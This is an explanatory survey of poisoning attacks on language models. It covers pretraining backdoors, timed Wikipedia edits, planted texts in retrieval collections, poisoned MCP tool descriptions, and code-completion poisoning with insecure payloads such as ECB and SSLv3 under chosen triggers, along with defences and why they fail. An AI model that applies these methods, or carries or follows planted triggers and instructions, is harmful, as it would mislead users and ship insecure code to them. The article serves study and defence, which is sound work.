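# Poisoning attacks on language models that complete code, retrieve documents and use tools

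## How language models complete code, answer from documents and choose tools

Poisoning a language model means planting data that the model later learns from or reads, in order to change its behaviour. The attacker often does not need to break into anything, because language models depend on material that strangers can write. Companies train code-writing models on programs from public repositories, chatbots look up answers on websites, and AI assistants call tools that third parties publish. An attacker who gets the right text into one of those places may be able to make a model recommend insecure code, give a false answer or call the wrong tool. The way each system works determines what the attacker has to write and where.

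A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability falls on "Paris". Software picks a likely token, appends it to the sequence and repeats this until the sentence or program is complete. The model computes the probabilities from its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. GPT-2, released in 2019, has more than a hundred million weights, and current models have far more.

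In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and set its weights by adjusting them, passage by passage, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The text is too long for anyone to read in full, and outsiders can change parts of it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents afresh, so whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large image collections. Other datasets are periodic copies of sites such as Wikipedia, and an editor who knows the schedule can make a malicious change just before the site is copied, leaving moderators too little time to undo it first. After the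 researchers disclosed the problem, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets studied adopted checks that downloaded content still matches the original.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples for a particular job, such as writing Python. It adjusts the same weights.

After training, the weights stay fixed, and everything else that shapes an answer must be in the context window, the tokens that the model can take into account at one time. The window holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question, any documents or tool descriptions that the application adds, and the answer so far. Markers separate these parts, and developers train models to treat them differently, but the model receives them all as one sequence of tokens. A sentence from a web page can therefore change the output without changing the weights.

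An attacker can target the model's weights by tampering with its training data, or target its context by tampering with the data the application retrieves while in use. Researchers disagree on whether the second kind of attack counts as poisoning.

### Code completion

Programmers had automatic completion long before language models. The older systems rely on static analysis, which examines code without running it. If a programmer types the name of a variable that holds a date, the editor works out the variable's type and lists the operations available for dates. Security tools also use static analysis, but to find known faults, such as lines that select an outdated encryption setting.

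Such a list of permitted completions can be very long, and most entries are things nobody would write at that point. A language model ranks them by likelihood. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) studied two such models. One, Pythia, which Microsoft deployed in its Visual Studio editor, represented a program as a tree of syntactic elements. The other, built on GPT-2, processed the program as plain text, including comments. Both used only the code before the cursor.

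Suppose a programmer is writing a call to AES, a standard cipher, and stops where the call needs an encryption mode. Several modes are valid, and the rules of the programming language don't favor the safer ones. One mode, ECB, encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks produce identical output, which leaks information about the original data. A code-completion model ranks the modes by what programmers chose in similar code in its training files, so anyone who can change enough of those files can change the ranking.

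Developers train completion models on thousands of public repositories, and the owner of any of them can poison the training data by adding or altering files. Developers usually picked repositories by their stars, which users of the hosting site GitHub give to projects, but this is a weak filter. Schuster and colleagues found that about 600 stars put a Python repository among the top 5,000. Several websites offered stars for sale.

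The people who handle the model itself, either the maker of an editor plugin or the operator of the training server, are a second group of possible attackers. They can alter the weights directly, which is called model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker alters only the training files. Changed weights are hard to notice because the weights are a file of numbers that changes with every round of training. Software teams can trace each line of code to the person who submitted it, but they typically keep no such history for weights.

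These 2020 systems offered a short list of suggestions. Newer coding assistants write whole functions, and many also retrieve code and documentation while they work.

### Answering from a collection of documents

A model's weights contain no information about events after its training or about a company's private files. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies this information by fetching relevant texts and putting them into the model's context along with the question. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) divides a RAG system into a knowledge database, a retriever and a language model.

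The retriever turns texts into embeddings, lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One encoder, f, converts the question Q, and another (or the same one), g, converts each text T in the database. The relevance of a text is then

S(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T))

where Sim is a measure of closeness between two lists of numbers. A common choice is the dot product, which multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Real embeddings run to hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. Let a question about the boiling point of water have the embedding (0.6, 0.8). A text about boiling water in the mountains, at (0.8, 0.6), scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A text about water prices, at (1, 0), scores 0.6, and one about violin strings, at (0, −1), scores −0.8. The retriever passes on the k best texts, the "top-k". With k = 2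 the model receives the first two and answers from them.

The score depends on the wording of the question and the text, not on who wrote the text or whether it is true. A large collection gives little protection, because the model bases its answer on the few highest-scoring texts. One of the databases that Zou and colleagues used held 2,681,468 texts, but a planted text only has to outscore the handful that deal with the same question.

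Working systems have more steps than this. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe them in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The system takes documents from their original sources, then indexes them by cutting them into chunks and computing the chunks' embeddings. It later retrieves chunks, may rank them a second time, and puts the chosen ones into a prompt, which the model uses to generate an answer for the user. An attacker can interfere at several of these steps, for example by tampering with the retriever. But in 42 of the 64 papers that the survey classifies as mainly about attacks, the attacker plants content before retrieval.

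Who can plant malicious text depends on where the collection comes from. If it comes from Wikipedia, any editor can, but volunteers undo vandalism within a few minutes on average, so the text has to be in place when the system copies the page. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. If the collection comes from the open web, the owner of any website that the system indexes can plant text. Neither group can write to a company's internal collection, but an employee who can add to the shared files can.

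### Choosing and calling tools

A language model produces only text, so it needs tools to look up the weather, query a database or send an e-mail. A tool is outside software that the surrounding application runs on the model's behalf. An agent is an application in which a model plans and carries out a task by calling tools.

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. The project that maintains MCP counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An MCP server is a program that offers tools. It can run on the user's computer or elsewhere on the internet. The application that contains the model, called the host, can connect to many servers at once.

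Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, uses a harmless weather tool as its example. The tool is named `get_weather` and has the description "Get current weather information for a location". Its input schema, the formal list of parameters, requires one entry, a location, which a short note defines as a city name or zip code. The exchange goes as follows.

1. The host asks the server for its list of tools.
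2. It places the names, descriptions and parameters in the model's context, usually in the system prompt.
3. A user asks about the weather in New York, and the model produces the name of the tool with "New York" as the location.
4. The host sends this call to the server, and the server returns a temperature and a line about clouds.
5. That result goes into the context too, and the model writes its answer.

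The server's operator controls the text that arrives in steps 1 and 4. The operator can also change the list later, and the protocol has a notification for this. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the host as trusted and every server as untrusted, because descriptions from all connected servers end up in the same context. The specification recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a call.

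When there are too many tools to list, the agent first has to narrow them down. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe a two-step procedure for this in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*. A retriever compares the user's task with the document that accompanies each tool and keeps the k closest matches, as it would with encyclopedia articles. The model then selects one of those k tools. The choice depends mainly on each tool's name and description, which the tool's publisher writes.

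Skills, a more recent format, are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to perform a particular kind of task. Anthropic gives the example of a skill that lets its model Claude fill in PDF forms. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder with one required file, which contains a name, a description of up to 1,024 characters and then the instructions. The agent loads skills in stages to save space in the context window. At startup it loads only each skill's name and description, which take about 100 tokens. It loads the full instructions, for which the specification recommends fewer than 5,000 tokens, when a task seems to need them, and opens scripts and reference files only as needed. In an experimental field, a skill's author can list tools that are pre-approved to run. A tool description is supposed to inform the model about a function,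 whereas a skill's text is meant to be followed, so an instruction is less of a warning sign in a skill than in a tool description.

Publishing a tool is easy. The official MCP Registry, a public catalogue still in preview, accepts any server that the public can install or reach. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, publishers must prove that they own the GitHub account or internet domain in the server's name. This establishes where a server comes from but does not verify what the server does. The registry leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and to the marketplaces that reuse its entries. Model Context Protocol (2025) described those entries as self-reported and invited the community to flag malicious ones. The maintainers remove malware when they find it, but in the registry's *moderation policy* they advise users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

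### How researchers measure attacks and detectors

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model produces the result the attacker chose. If an attacker picks 100 questions and the system gives the planted answer to 90 of them, the rate is 90%. Researchers define the rate differently, so readers can seldom compare percentages from different papers without checking the definitions. Zou and colleagues divide by all the questions under attack, while Li and colleagues leave out invalid replies. With 100 attempts, 20 invalid replies and 40 successes, the first method gives 40% and the second 50%. For code completion, Schuster and colleagues report how often the insecure option ranks first or among the first five, but a programmer still has to accept it.

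A detector can wrongly flag clean items or miss poisoned ones. Its false-positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. At a rate of 1%, a database of 2,681,468 clean texts would produce about 26,800 false alarms. A detector with a low false-positive rate can still miss most poisoned items. Shi and colleagues tested one that looks for stretches of improbable text. It flagged fewer than 1% of the benign tool documents but missed 85.71% of the malicious ones produced by one version of their attack.

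Most detectors give each item a score and let the user choose the threshold for flagging it. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the scores without setting a threshold. It is the probability that a random poisoned item scores above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two poisoned items score 0.9 and 0.4 and three clean ones score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the poisoned item scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many poisoned items at the low false-positive rate needed for a large collection.

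How much the attacker knows also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the system's internals, such as a retriever's weights, and can calculate which wording will score highest. Such access is plausible. Zou and colleagues point out that ChatRTX, a document chatbot from the chip maker NVIDIA, used by default a retriever that anyone could download. A black-box attacker has no such access, though papers again differ on the details. Many security researchers let a black-box attacker send queries and study the replies, but Zou and colleagues allow no queries to the retriever or the language model. Li and colleagues withhold the agent's weights and its users' questions but let the attacker inspect the tools on the other servers. Shi and colleagues use the term "no-box" for their setting, in which the attacker can neither query the system nor see its other tools.

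## What counts as poisoning, and how these attacks differ from poisoning a pretraining corpus

Language-model researchers took the word "poisoning" from work on image classifiers, where it meant tampering with training data. Many still use it that way. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) count any adversarial attack on a model's training or fine-tuning as poisoning. They found 65 papers on such attacks and left out attacks on models already trained. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same narrow sense, in which the attacker adds malicious samples to a training set.

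By that standard, planting a false document in a RAG system's collection is not poisoning, because it doesn't change the model's weights. Although Zou and colleagues named their attack PoisonedRAG, they more or less accept this distinction, calling what the attack does "knowledge corruption" and contrasting it with earlier attacks that poison a training dataset.

People who study agents use "poisoning" more broadly. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) counts corrupting an agent's memory or retrieval store as poisoning, as well as corrupting the model during training. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) names retrieval and the model as the two main sources of poisoning in agents. *Trojan Horse* (2026), which covers attacks on coding agents through repositories, lists memory poisoning, tool poisoning and environment poisoning (for example, through web pages).

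The broad use of "poisoning" makes sense because in all these attacks someone plants material where a model will later pick it up, and the harm falls on a user who has done nothing unusual. Xu and colleagues point out that content planted before retrieval can keep working across many queries and sessions, unlike a malicious prompt typed once. But the broad term covers attacks with quite different remedies, so it helps to distinguish training-time poisoning, which changes the model's weights, from inference-time poisoning, which changes only a store that the model reads while in use.

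Poisoning during training includes both data poisoning and model poisoning, which Fendley and colleagues distinguish by who controls the training. A data poisoner leaves training to the victim, while a model poisoner can change the procedure, for example by rewriting the formula that scores the model's errors, and then gives the victim the finished model. A model poisoner may also alter the data. Data poisoning is harder because the victim decides how much clean data to add and how fast the model learns. Many data-poisoning papers reduce this difficulty by assuming that the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can test the attack on it beforehand.

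### Prompt injection, adversarial examples and malware

Prompt injection is the attack most closely related to poisoning. It means text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction although its author had no authority to give one. *SEAL* (2026), a paper about tool poisoning, distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker controls the user's query, from indirect injection, in which the attacker puts instructions into outside content that an agent encounters as it works, such as retrieved memories and tool descriptions. A tool description that contains such instructions is therefore an injection and, in the wide sense, a poisoned tool. "Poisoning" refers to how the text got there and "injection" to how it acts on the model, so either can occur without the other. Someone who types an override into a chatbot is using injection but hasn't planted anything. Adding a false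 date to an encyclopedia is poisoning, even though the date doesn't instruct the model to do anything.

Zou and colleagues add two practical differences. An injected instruction has no effect on a RAG system unless the retriever fetches it, a step that researchers studying prompt injection had not considered. Injected instructions are also easy to spot, and Zou and colleagues cite studies from 2024 or earlier in which detectors caught most of them and raised few false alarms. Their own planted texts contain false statements but no instructions.

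An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a trained model gets it wrong, and it affects only the model's response to that input. Xu and colleagues describe an attack called GGPP that adds calculated tokens to a query so that the retriever fetches false documents, without changing the collection. Adversarial examples and poisoning overlap when an attacker uses the same sort of calculation on a text and then plants it in the collection. The text is then both an adversarial example for the retriever and a poisoned item.

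Ordinary malware is a program that does harm when it runs, whether or not a language model is involved. A poisoned source file can cause harm without ever running, because the model learns from its text. Malware and poisoning overlap in tools and skills, which can contain both a malicious script and a misleading description, and in attacks that lead a coding assistant to import a harmful package. A virus scanner is suited to detecting the malicious script, but not a misleading description in plain English.

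### How many documents it takes to poison pretraining

Fendley and colleagues express the size of a data-poisoning attack as a poison rate:

PR = (poisoned training items) / (all training items)

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. Under this assumption, the threat shrinks as models grow, because developers train larger models on more text and the attacker must supply more poisoned text. For a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens.

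Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that view in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, with what they describe as the largest pretraining poisoning experiments to date. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a given computing budget. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and trained every set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

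The researchers planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The model was meant to produce gibberish when a prompt contained a certain phrase and to write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, the trigger and random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests shows up only after the model has learned to refuse them.

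The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is a number that rises as a text becomes less probable, and a rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, while with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text of the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% of that of the largest. The attack worked as well on the largest model even though the poisoned share was about twenty times smaller.

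Souly and colleagues also tested a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model from 2023 with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. Putting many of them into one training step made each less effective, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour.

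#### Fine-tuning

The same held for fine-tuning, though the models tested are now old. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed them. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed. They also planted the switch-to-German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

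To these GPT-3.5-turbo results the researchers fitted a formula, with β for the number of poisoned examples and n for the size of the whole dataset:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

For β = 50, the formula gives 97% at n = 1,000 and 95% at n = 100,000. For β = 20, it gives 47% and 27%. More clean data therefore dilutes a weak attack noticeably but barely affects a strong one, hence "near-constant" in the paper's title. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the curve describes these experiments but is a poor basis for extrapolation.

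#### What later training does to the backdoor

A backdoor is easier to plant than to preserve through later training. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero. They also imitated alignment, later training that teaches a model to behave as its developer wants, by showing the models German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30% and almost removed the backdoor from Pythia. The researchers acknowledge that they did not show an attack lasting through realistic later training. But in a 2024 experiment that they cite, backdoors in a model from Anthropic's Claude family survived standard safety training, although the experimenters had inserted them by fine-tuning.

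*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) credits Souly and colleagues with backdoors that survive later training, which is more than they claim. But it does identify a real gap. The pretraining studies looked at what chatbots write, while this paper examines whether poisoned pretraining text can make an agent carry out an action after all of its training. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. Their figure of 250 documents is for a backdoor that produces gibberish, which is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, so other backdoors may need more.

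### How much of Wikipedia an attacker could change in time

Souly and colleagues placed the poisoned documents in the corpus themselves. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues studied whether an outsider could get such documents into a corpus, using Wikipedia as their test case for sites whose moderators soon undo bad edits.

The official copying of the English edition took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order. From earlier copies, the researchers could usually predict when an article would be copied to within 30 minutes, though the actual times of the earlier copying were uncertain by about another 30 minutes. They then used 18 months of public edit records to measure how long bad edits last, and found that about 32% of the reversals took more than an hour.

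From these two measurements, they calculated how many edits would be in place when an article was copied. They counted an edit only if it came before the earliest time the article might have been copied, and weighted it by its chance of surviving until the latest such time. With the best choice of timing, the result was 6.5% of documents. For other languages, it ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, partly because smaller editions are quicker to copy, which makes the copying time easier to predict.

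The 6.5% figure is an untested estimate because, for ethical reasons, Carlini and colleagues made no edits to Wikipedia. They say that limits on editing speed and IP address bans would probably keep an attacker well below it. But they allowed only one attempt per article, and a persistent attacker could try again. Falling short of 6.5% hardly matters given the later result, because a few hundred documents are a tiny part of that share of Wikipedia. The people who build a training corpus may still filter those documents out.

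The estimate applies to a RAG system only if the system takes its articles from the official copy, not the live site. Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy back while trusted moderators correct it. By their figures, waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

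### The four settings compared

Poisoning a code model's training files works much like poisoning a pretraining corpus. Poisoning a retrieval collection or a tool description differs from both in nearly every way that matters to a defender.

| | Pretraining corpus | Training files of a code model | Retrieval collection | Tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | Web documents, and through them the weights | Source files, and through them the weights | Texts in the store | A tool's name, description, parameters or output |
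| Must the attacker supply the trigger? | Yes, if it is an unusual phrase | Often not, since ordinary features of a programmer's code can serve | Usually not, since the user's question serves | Usually not, since the user's task or the tool's presence in the list serves |
| Unit of size | Documents, or a share of the tokens | Files or examples, or a share of them | Usually texts per target question | Tools or servers |
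| When it takes effect | After the next training run, in every copy of the model | After the next training or fine-tuning run | Once the system has indexed the text and a matching question arrives | Once the host loads the tool list, or when a tool returns its result |
| How the defender removes it | Retraining without the documents; further clean training may only weaken it | The same, for the affected model | Deleting the text and its entry in the index | Disconnecting the server or restoring the old description |
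| Evidence left | The documents, if the developer kept the exact corpus; the weights are hard to read | The repository's history, including who submitted each line | The text itself, and any log of what the system retrieved | The description that the host received, if the host kept a copy |

The row on triggers matters because a backdoor tied to a rare phrase does nothing until that phrase appears in the model's input. The attacker has to use the model personally or get the phrase into something that a victim's model processes. Fendley and colleagues use the term "identity trigger" for attacks that rely on inputs that occur anyway, without the attacker changing them at the time of use. Code models are a natural target for these attacks because programmers often work on the same tasks.

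Attacks that poison a similar percentage of the text can differ greatly in their effects. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents, 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each question in a collection of 2,681,468, or 0.00019%. The 250 documents produce a behaviour that works in every copy of the model for anyone who supplies the trigger. The five texts produce one wrong answer to one question in one collection, so an attacker who wants to corrupt 100 answers by the same method needs 500 texts. A single tool description may count as only one poisoned item, yet it reaches every user who connects to that server, whatever they ask.

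Not all retrieval attacks can be measured per question. Of the 64 attack papers in Xu and colleagues' survey, 31 study attacks on queries unknown in advance or on records that the attacker discovers during the attack. It makes sense to measure these attacks by the share of future traffic that a planted text affects. Any claim that one setting is "easier to poison" than another should include at least the number of planted items, the number of people affected and the work needed to plant the items.

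### Three hard cases

Suppose someone adds a misleading file to a public repository. A company trains a code model on the repository, and a programmer's assistant later opens the same file while fixing a bug. Training on the file is poisoning under either definition, but the assistant opening it is poisoning only under the wider one. *Trojan Horse* would classify the second case as environment poisoning. Deleting the file afterwards protects the next programmer whose assistant would have opened it, but the trained model keeps whatever it learned. A report that counts only files will miss that this one file caused two incidents.

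A prompt injection can also lead to training-time poisoning. *A Survey on Agentic Security* describes an attack in which a prompt injection misleads one agent while developers are recording its work. The developers then train a second agent on the recordings, and the misbehaviour passes into its weights.

The next case is a false sentence in a company's wiki, such as a wrong date for the end of a product's support. It contains no instruction, so it is not prompt injection. If a RAG system retrieves it, the narrow definition excludes it, but the wide one includes it if someone planted it to change the system's answers. An employee who got the date wrong would have produced the same sentence and the same wrong answer, and no detector can infer intent from the text. Xu and colleagues see a general weakness in many defences, which look for text that stands out from its surroundings, whereas the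 newer attacks use fluent text that fits the collection. If the company also trains a model on the wiki, the sentence becomes training data and the narrow definition covers it too. However, the experiments of Souly and colleagues, which needed 250 documents that all taught the same behaviour, give no reason to think that one such sentence would change the model's answers.

Finally, a retrieved text may give the model an instruction, such as to refuse every question about a certain firm. This is only prompt injection under the narrow definition but also poisoning under the wide one, so surveys have to decide where to count it. Xu and colleagues classify each paper by where the attacker first acts, so they count an instruction planted in the collection as knowledge poisoning, with exploitation of the model's context as a secondary feature. Under that rule, only one of their 64 attack papers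 belongs mainly to context exploitation. A survey that sorted by the form of the text would report many more injections from the same literature. Defenders have to deal with both planted instructions and false information. A filter for instructions may stop this text but miss the false support date. A check on who may edit the wiki could stop either, unless the attacker is an employee with permission to edit it.

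## Poisoned training code that makes a model suggest insecure code

An attacker who poisons a code model's training files needs a trigger that appears in other people's programs without the attacker's help. Schuster and colleagues (2020; presented at USENIX Security in 2021) found such triggers in the choices programmers routinely make. For example, anyone who encrypts data with a standard library has to choose an encryption mode, and the completion model offers suggestions at that point. If the model has learned to recommend an insecure mode, the attacker doesn't need to do anything else. This attack affects code that the victim writes, whereas earlier attacks on code models made a model misjudge code that the attacker had altered, such as a malicious app meant to pass as harmless.

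A good payload looks plausible and does serious damage once a programmer accepts it. The researchers tried three, all mistakes that programmers were already making on their own: ECB mode; SSLv3, an obsolete version of the protocol that protects web connections; and too few rounds in the calculation that turns a password into an encryption key, which lets a thief test guesses faster.

### How ECB gets to the top of the list

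Suppose a clinic uses ECB to encrypt a table in which each patient's diagnosis fills one of AES's 16-byte blocks. All patients with the same diagnosis then have the same encrypted block. Someone who steals the table can't read the diagnoses but can see which patients share one, and if they know one patient's diagnosis, they learn who else has it. CBC, a common alternative, combines each block with the encrypted form of the block before it and starts from a random value, so identical blocks encrypt differently. The program runs equally well in either mode, and a test that encrypts and then decrypts a message will pass with both.

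To make a model prefer ECB, the attacker first searches a large collection of public code for lines where programmers choose an encryption mode. These lines are the trigger contexts. The attacker then inserts such lines, each completed with ECB, into ordinary files from popular repositories. A model trained on these files ranks ECB higher among its suggestions.

The encryption module has features besides modes, and a model trained on hundreds of files in which the module's name precedes "ECB" might suggest ECB wherever the module appears. Programmers would notice that, so the attacker adds files that use the module's other features correctly, which keeps the model's other suggestions accurate. The poisoned files didn't have to work, since nobody runs training data, but Schuster and colleagues made sure they were syntactically valid Python, because files with syntax errors are easy to filter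 out. Most of the attacks used 800 files of each kind.

### Poisoning one project's suggestions

In a targeted attack, only one repository, company or developer gets the bad suggestion. The attacker looks for text that occurs in most of the target's files and hardly anywhere else, such as a copyright notice, an author's name or the name of a module that every file imports. These features must be near the top of the file, because the models of 2020 used only the code before the cursor. In the poisoned examples, files that contain a feature continue with ECB and files without one continue with CBC, so the model learns to suggest ECB mainly in the target's files.

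Suitable features are common. Schuster and colleagues examined more than 200 repositories and found that in half of them, three features covered most of the files. When they included comments, the proportion rose to 60%. The secure examples also help the attacker by making the model less likely than before to recommend ECB to everyone else, so fewer people have a reason to complain.

### Results on Pythia and GPT-2

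The researchers trained both models on 2,800 popular Python repositories and kept others back for testing. For data poisoning, they added the poisoned files to this collection and trained a model from scratch. For model poisoning, they trained a finished model further on the poisoned files alone.

One test program downloads music from a streaming service and encrypts its requests. Before the attack, the GPT-2 model gave CBC a probability of 92.9% at the point where the program chooses a mode, and ECB 3.8%. After targeted model poisoning it gave ECB 100%, rounded to one decimal place. In four files from other projects, the average probability of ECB fell from 5.6% to zero. (This program and another of the three in the case studies already misused encryption in other ways, as a reviewer of the paper noticed.)

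In a larger test, the researchers inserted trigger lines into many files from the held-out repositories and counted how often the model's first suggestion was the payload. Before the attacks, this happened in fewer than 4% of cases in every set-up. The table gives the figures after the attacks. For targeted attacks, the second number is for files outside the target.

| Model and payload | Model poisoning, no target | Model poisoning, target / others | Data poisoning, no target | Data poisoning, target / others |
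|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 100% | 73.6% / 0.3% | 100% | 49.5% / 22.0% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 93.0% | 69.6% / 0.8% | 90.5% | 46.3% / 25.0% |
| GPT-2, few rounds | 100% | 71.5% / 0.1% | 77.4% | 37.7% / 25.4% |
| Pythia, ECB | 0.1% | 27.3% / 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 92.7% | 58.2% / 3.3% | 39.5% | 96.7% / 11.7% |

In almost all the model-poisoning cases, the probability the model assigned to the payload rose from 0–20% to 30–100%. The exception was ECB on Pythia, where the attack usually moved ECB into the top five suggestions but seldom to first place.

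The last column is the most relevant to the threat from strangers, who can add files to public repositories but can't change the model's weights. On GPT-2, an untargeted attack through training files worked nearly as well as model poisoning. A targeted one was much less precise. It made ECB the first suggestion in about half of the target's files and more than a fifth of everyone else's, even though the researchers used 3,000 insecure and 3,000 secure examples. This suggests that an attacker who wants to affect only one company would do better to control the model itself.

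Neither attack made the models noticeably worse at completing code. Before the attacks, GPT-2's first five suggestions included the programmer's actual choice 92.7% of the time. That share fell to about 92% after most model-poisoning attacks and did not change after data poisoning. The tests somewhat favored the attacker, however, because the researchers took the identifying features from the same files they used to test the attack. A real attacker would have an older version of the project and would need the new files to resemble the old ones.

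### Why the defences of 2020 fell short

A developer could try to spot poisoned files by inspecting them. The 800 insecure examples total about 180,000 lines. Only 1.5% of repositories are that large, but they supply about 42% of the training code, so a developer can hardly discard them. An attacker could also spread the files over several repositories. Schuster and colleagues used a program that detects copied code to check whether files aimed at a project resembled it suspiciously, but those files matched the project slightly less than randomly chosen files did. Searching the training data for a project's identifying features would probably work, but someone would have to do it separately for every project that might be a target.

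The next two methods use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a file. Activation clustering sorts files into two groups by their activations and treats one group as poisoned. The spectral-signature method scores each file by how far its activations lie along the direction in which the files differ most, and flags files with high scores. Both methods need some known poisoned examples, and the researchers gave the defender the attacker's own files, which no real defender would have. Even with this advantage, clustering flagged 86% of the poisoned files and 81% of the clean ones in the untargeted ECB attack on GPT-2. The best result came from spectral signatures against the targeted SSLv3 attack on Pythia, where the method caught every poisoned file but would also have discarded 17.8% of the clean training code. Both methods came from research on image classifiers,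 and they probably fail here because a poisoned source file is almost entirely ordinary code, with a line or two added.

Fine-pruning is meant to repair the model rather than clean the data. The defender removes the internal units that are least active on normal input, then retrains the model on code known to be clean. This worked on GPT-2, where ECB went from being the first suggestion in every file to being first in none. It worked only partly on Pythia, where SSLv3 was still the first suggestion in 37.7% of cases after the untargeted attack. Fine-pruning also lowered accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points on GPT-2 and 6.9 on Pythia, more than the attack itself had. Schuster and colleagues considered this loss too large. That is debatable for GPT-2, since a company that writes security software might accept losing two points, but it would still need clean, representative code for the retraining.

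### Formatting as a trigger

GPT-2 and Pythia are old models, but attackers can also use naturally occurring triggers against much larger ones. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) uses the layout of the code as the trigger. Many teams run an automatic formatter that sets line breaks and spacing in a fixed style, and 68% of the popular Python repositories the researchers reviewed require contributors to follow such a style. A victim whose formatter produces the style the attacker chose unknowingly puts the trigger into every prompt.

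In this model poisoning attack, the attacker fine-tunes an open model, publishes it and advertises it as secure. In the first of two rounds of fine-tuning, the model learns from real code to continue a file in whatever style it finds. In the second, it trains on pairs of examples that teach it to write vulnerable code when a file is in the trigger style and secure code otherwise. When the researchers left out the first round, the attack succeeded slightly less often on real files, and the model wrote vulnerable code more often in files without the trigger.

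The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which the researchers describe as the best open code model as of May 2025. One of the five payloads makes the model leave out checks on outside input. On the researchers' generated test files, the poisoned model wrote vulnerable code in 94.9% of cases with the trigger style and 3.2% without it. On real files in which a program fetches data from elsewhere, the figures were 90.9% and 5.8%. On a random selection of real files, the attack succeeded in 46.8% of cases. The payload for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an outsider's input run as code in a web page, did about as well on generated files and better on real ones, succeeding in 95.2% of cases on relevant files and 83.2% on the random selection. The payload for SQL injection, a flaw that lets an outsider's input become part of a database command, succeeded less often, in 67.2%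 of cases on generated files, 35.3% on relevant real files and 1.0% on the random selection.

The model also lost more of its general ability than GPT-2 had. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, it solved 85.4% before poisoning and between 73.8% and 82.9% afterwards, depending on the payload. Users might notice the drop if they compared the poisoned model with the original. On a smaller model, further training on 8,000 secure scripts reduced the SQL attack's success rate from 72.4% to 60.2% but had no effect on the input-checking attack.

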